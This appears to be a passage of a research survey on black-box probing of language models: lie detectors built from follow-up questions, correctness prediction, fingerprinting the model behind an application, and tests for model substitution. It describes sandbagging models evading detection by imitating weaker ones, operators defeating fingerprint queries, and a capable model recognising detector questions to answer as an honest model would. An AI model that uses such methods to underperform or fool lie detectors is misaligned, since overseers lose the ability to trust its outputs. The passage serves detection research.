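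Fine-tuning is probably not the main cause. When Cooney and colleagues produced the hidden-gender behaviour with a system prompt instead, the unrelated questions still did little better than chance. The kind of lie seems to matter more. The models that Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned had learned to answer every question falsely, which should affect unrelated replies too. A model that hides one fact and is otherwise truthful gives the classifier much less to detect.

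Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is also hard to detect from outputs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that evaded black-box detection by imitating weaker models. Harmless quirks in other models caused false alarms.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Sam and colleagues use about 50 follow-up questions, 40 of them written by GPT-4, to predict whether a model's answer is right. They also use the model's stated confidence before and after answering and, for questions with fixed options, the probabilities of the options. The table compares this method's AUC with the AUC from a single question about confidence, asked after the model answers. Both datasets contain factual questions with open-ended answers.

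| Model | Natural Questions, one question | Natural Questions, full vector | SQuAD, one question | SQuAD, full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.819 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.850 | 0.948 | 0.793 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.798 | 0.953 | 0.782 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.590 | 0.711 |

The method works very well on the Llama models, where it also beats classifiers that read the hidden state. It works much less well on the two OpenAI models, even though it is meant for models that can only be reached through an interface. On Natural Questions, the full vector adds almost nothing for the OpenAI models, and checking whether ten sampled answers agree does slightly better for GPT-4o mini (0.696). It is unclear why the results differ between the Llama and OpenAI models.

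Results on other tasks also vary. For GPT-4o mini, the AUC was 0.73 on school mathematics and 0.79 on programming problems, both well above the alternatives. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.62 for all five models.

The classifiers transfer fairly well. One trained on SQuAD scored 0.896 on Natural Questions with Llama 3 70B, and one trained on the 8B model scored 0.830 on the 70B model. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated passages of text also gave useful predictions, though generally worse ones, so the predictions don't depend entirely on the content of the questions. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions were enough for an AUC of about 0.90.

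*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) takes the scores from several existing uncertainty methods as inputs and uses labelled answers to learn how likely a response is to be correct.

### Identifying the model behind an application

Sam and colleagues also used their vectors to identify models. A classifier distinguished GPT-4o mini from three other models with an AUC of 0.998. Another detected whether a model's system prompt contained an instruction to hide bugs in its code, with an accuracy of 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o mini. For instructions to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, the accuracy was 87% and 93%. That test used three harmful and three helpful prompts, a small sample of what an adversary might write.

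Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, consider the harder case of a model inside an application, where the investigator sees only text and doesn't know the system prompt or the temperature. A good query should get very different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different settings. A greedy search chose eight queries from about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's origin, requests that most models refuse, and questions in mixed languages.

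Language models often give wrong answers about their own origin. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, identifies itself as GPT-4. Such an error is still useful for classification if the model makes it consistently.

Pasquini and colleagues built the training set by running 42 model versions under 75 settings each, which gave 3,150 sets of eight answers. The settings differed in system prompt, temperature, and whether the application added retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A text-embedding model converts each query and answer into vectors, and a small Transformer classifies the set. The test used system prompts and other settings absent from the training data.

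The classifier identified the version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries, and about 90% of the time with the first three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at around 85%, which it confused with models fine-tuned from it. In a second version of the method, the network outputs a signature that the investigator compares with a database, so new models don't require retraining. When the researchers left a model out of training and only added its signature to the database, accuracy was 81.2%.

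### Fixed queries on newer services

LLMmap was much less accurate in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), which tested it on 12 newer models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, under 18 system prompts, many of them much longer than those in the original study. LLMmap picked the right model out of 27 candidates 36.6% of the time when its reference answers were collected under one general prompt. It reached 57.4% with references from the other system prompts and only 12 candidates. Unfamiliar models may explain part of the drop.

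Many services would not have answered the queries. A filter for off-topic messages rejected the query in 133 of the 144 combinations of query and service, and a jailbreak detector flagged four of the eight queries.

AdaptPrint avoids this by not using a fixed list. A language model writes a question suited to the service, such as a medical question for a medical assistant. All the candidates then answer the same question, continue the target's answer from part-way through, and reply to a follow-up about it. AdaptPrint picks the candidate whose text is most similar overall to the target's. It identified the target 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, and between 56% and 66% with one. Adapting queries to earlier answers helps here too, but the investigator has to query every candidate again for each new target.

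### Finding the parent of a fine-tuned model

Many public models are fine-tuned or compressed versions of others, and closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, identify the parent from the probabilities of the options A, B, C and D on 971 multiple-choice questions. They ask each question once as written and 13 more times with small edits, such as changes to the formatting. For edit $t$ and option $c$, they record

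$$r_{t,c}=\log p_t(c)-\log p_0(c),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the edit. An edit that halves an option's probability gives −0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

This gives 52 numbers per question. For each pair of models, the method keeps the 25 questions to which both models respond most strongly and measures the cosine similarity of the two response vectors, so no classifier needs training. For each of 22 models with documented parents, it ranked the right parent first among up to 19 candidates. LLMmap, which was not designed for this task, did so for 5 of the 22, and a method that compares hidden activations did so for 15.

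The choice of questions mattered less than the probabilities. The method found about 18 of the 22 parents with 25 random questions and 19 with all 971. The difference between 19 and 22 could be due to chance. The method needs 13,594 queries per model and an interface that returns the probabilities of all four options.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

A customer who pays for one model may only want to know whether the provider has swapped it for a cheaper one, which can be checked without a classifier. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, which compares answers to the same prompts from the provider's interface and from a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

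The test can use the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $s(u,v)$ count the positions at which two texts have the same token. If $u$ and $u'$ are independent answers from the first interface and $v$ and $v'$ from the second, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathbb{E}\,s(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,s(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,s(u,v).$$

Suppose one interface always returns "yes" and the other returns "yes" and "no" equally often. The three averages are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the result is $1+0.5-1=0.5$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical.

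Such a test needs no labelled population, but it only shows that the outputs differ, not which model produced them or why they differ. A new system prompt also changes the distribution of outputs, so the test works better with direct access to a model than through an application. This sensitivity probably contributed to the test's 7.5% accuracy in Li, Zhang and Meng's comparison.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found two further weaknesses in the test. When a provider replaced a smaller model with a compressed copy that stores its weights less precisely, the test detected this less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. It could also find large differences between copies of the same model, because providers run them with different software.

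Sam and colleagues' classifiers did far better at detecting compression, with an AUC of at least 0.97 even when distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same Llama model. But a method this sensitive might also flag an honest provider for using different software, and they would have to test for that separately.

Results from a method's own development set can be especially misleading. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tests a fingerprint based on how many tokens an interface reports for each prompt. The fingerprint was perfect in development, but on held-out models it applied to only half the cases and recognised only half the related pairs among those. The paper recommends fixing the threshold in advance and reserving a set of models for the final test.

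### Learning style instead of the property

A classifier of answers can easily pick up length, tone or formatting. These features may help identify a model, but a system prompt can change all three. AdaptPrint mostly failed on one model, MiMo-V2.5, because its answers were often much longer than the other models' answers and the similarity measure penalised the extra text. A measure that ignored the extra text identified MiMo-V2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but using it for all the models cut overall accuracy to 32.4%.

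A lie detector may learn some other feature that the lies in its training data share. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers that read hidden activations. In one test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A second test makes the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third has the model play a character with false beliefs. Every classifier failed at least one test, and many appeared to track whether the text followed instructions or how likely it was, rather than whether it was true.

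These classifiers use more than the model's outputs, but the problem comes from the training data, so it can also affect classifiers based on follow-up questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues ruled out one version of the problem, since their classifier also worked on fine-tuned models whose prompts contained no instruction to lie.

Adding a follow-up question does not reliably improve a detector that reads activations. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), asking the model whether it had responded truthfully improved detection for Llama models on two datasets and made no difference on a third, but it worsened detection for Qwen models.

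### Models that recognise the questions

The operator of a service can easily recognise a fixed list of odd questions. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who replaced suspicious answers with those of a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, until the investigator switched to other kinds of query.

A capable language model might recognise the list without the operator's help, particularly if the published questions are in its training data. It could then reply as an honest model would. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation hides how many questions there are, but each one still looks strange on its own. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that ambiguous questions would remain effective, because a lying model can't easily work out which reply would seem honest.

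There is little evidence on this. In Cooney and colleagues' study, the method did well on prompted lies even though half the prompts told the model to maintain its lie, but an instruction to deny lying doesn't cover how to answer an unrelated question. The researchers did not train any model to evade the detectors. They also did not measure models' awareness of being evaluated, which they call an unsolved challenge.

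An investigator can make the questions harder to recognize by changing them often. Each new list requires training a new classifier, but this may take little effort for a single model. Pacchiardi and colleagues needed as few as 30 labelled answers to reach an AUC above 0.9 on lies like those in the training data.
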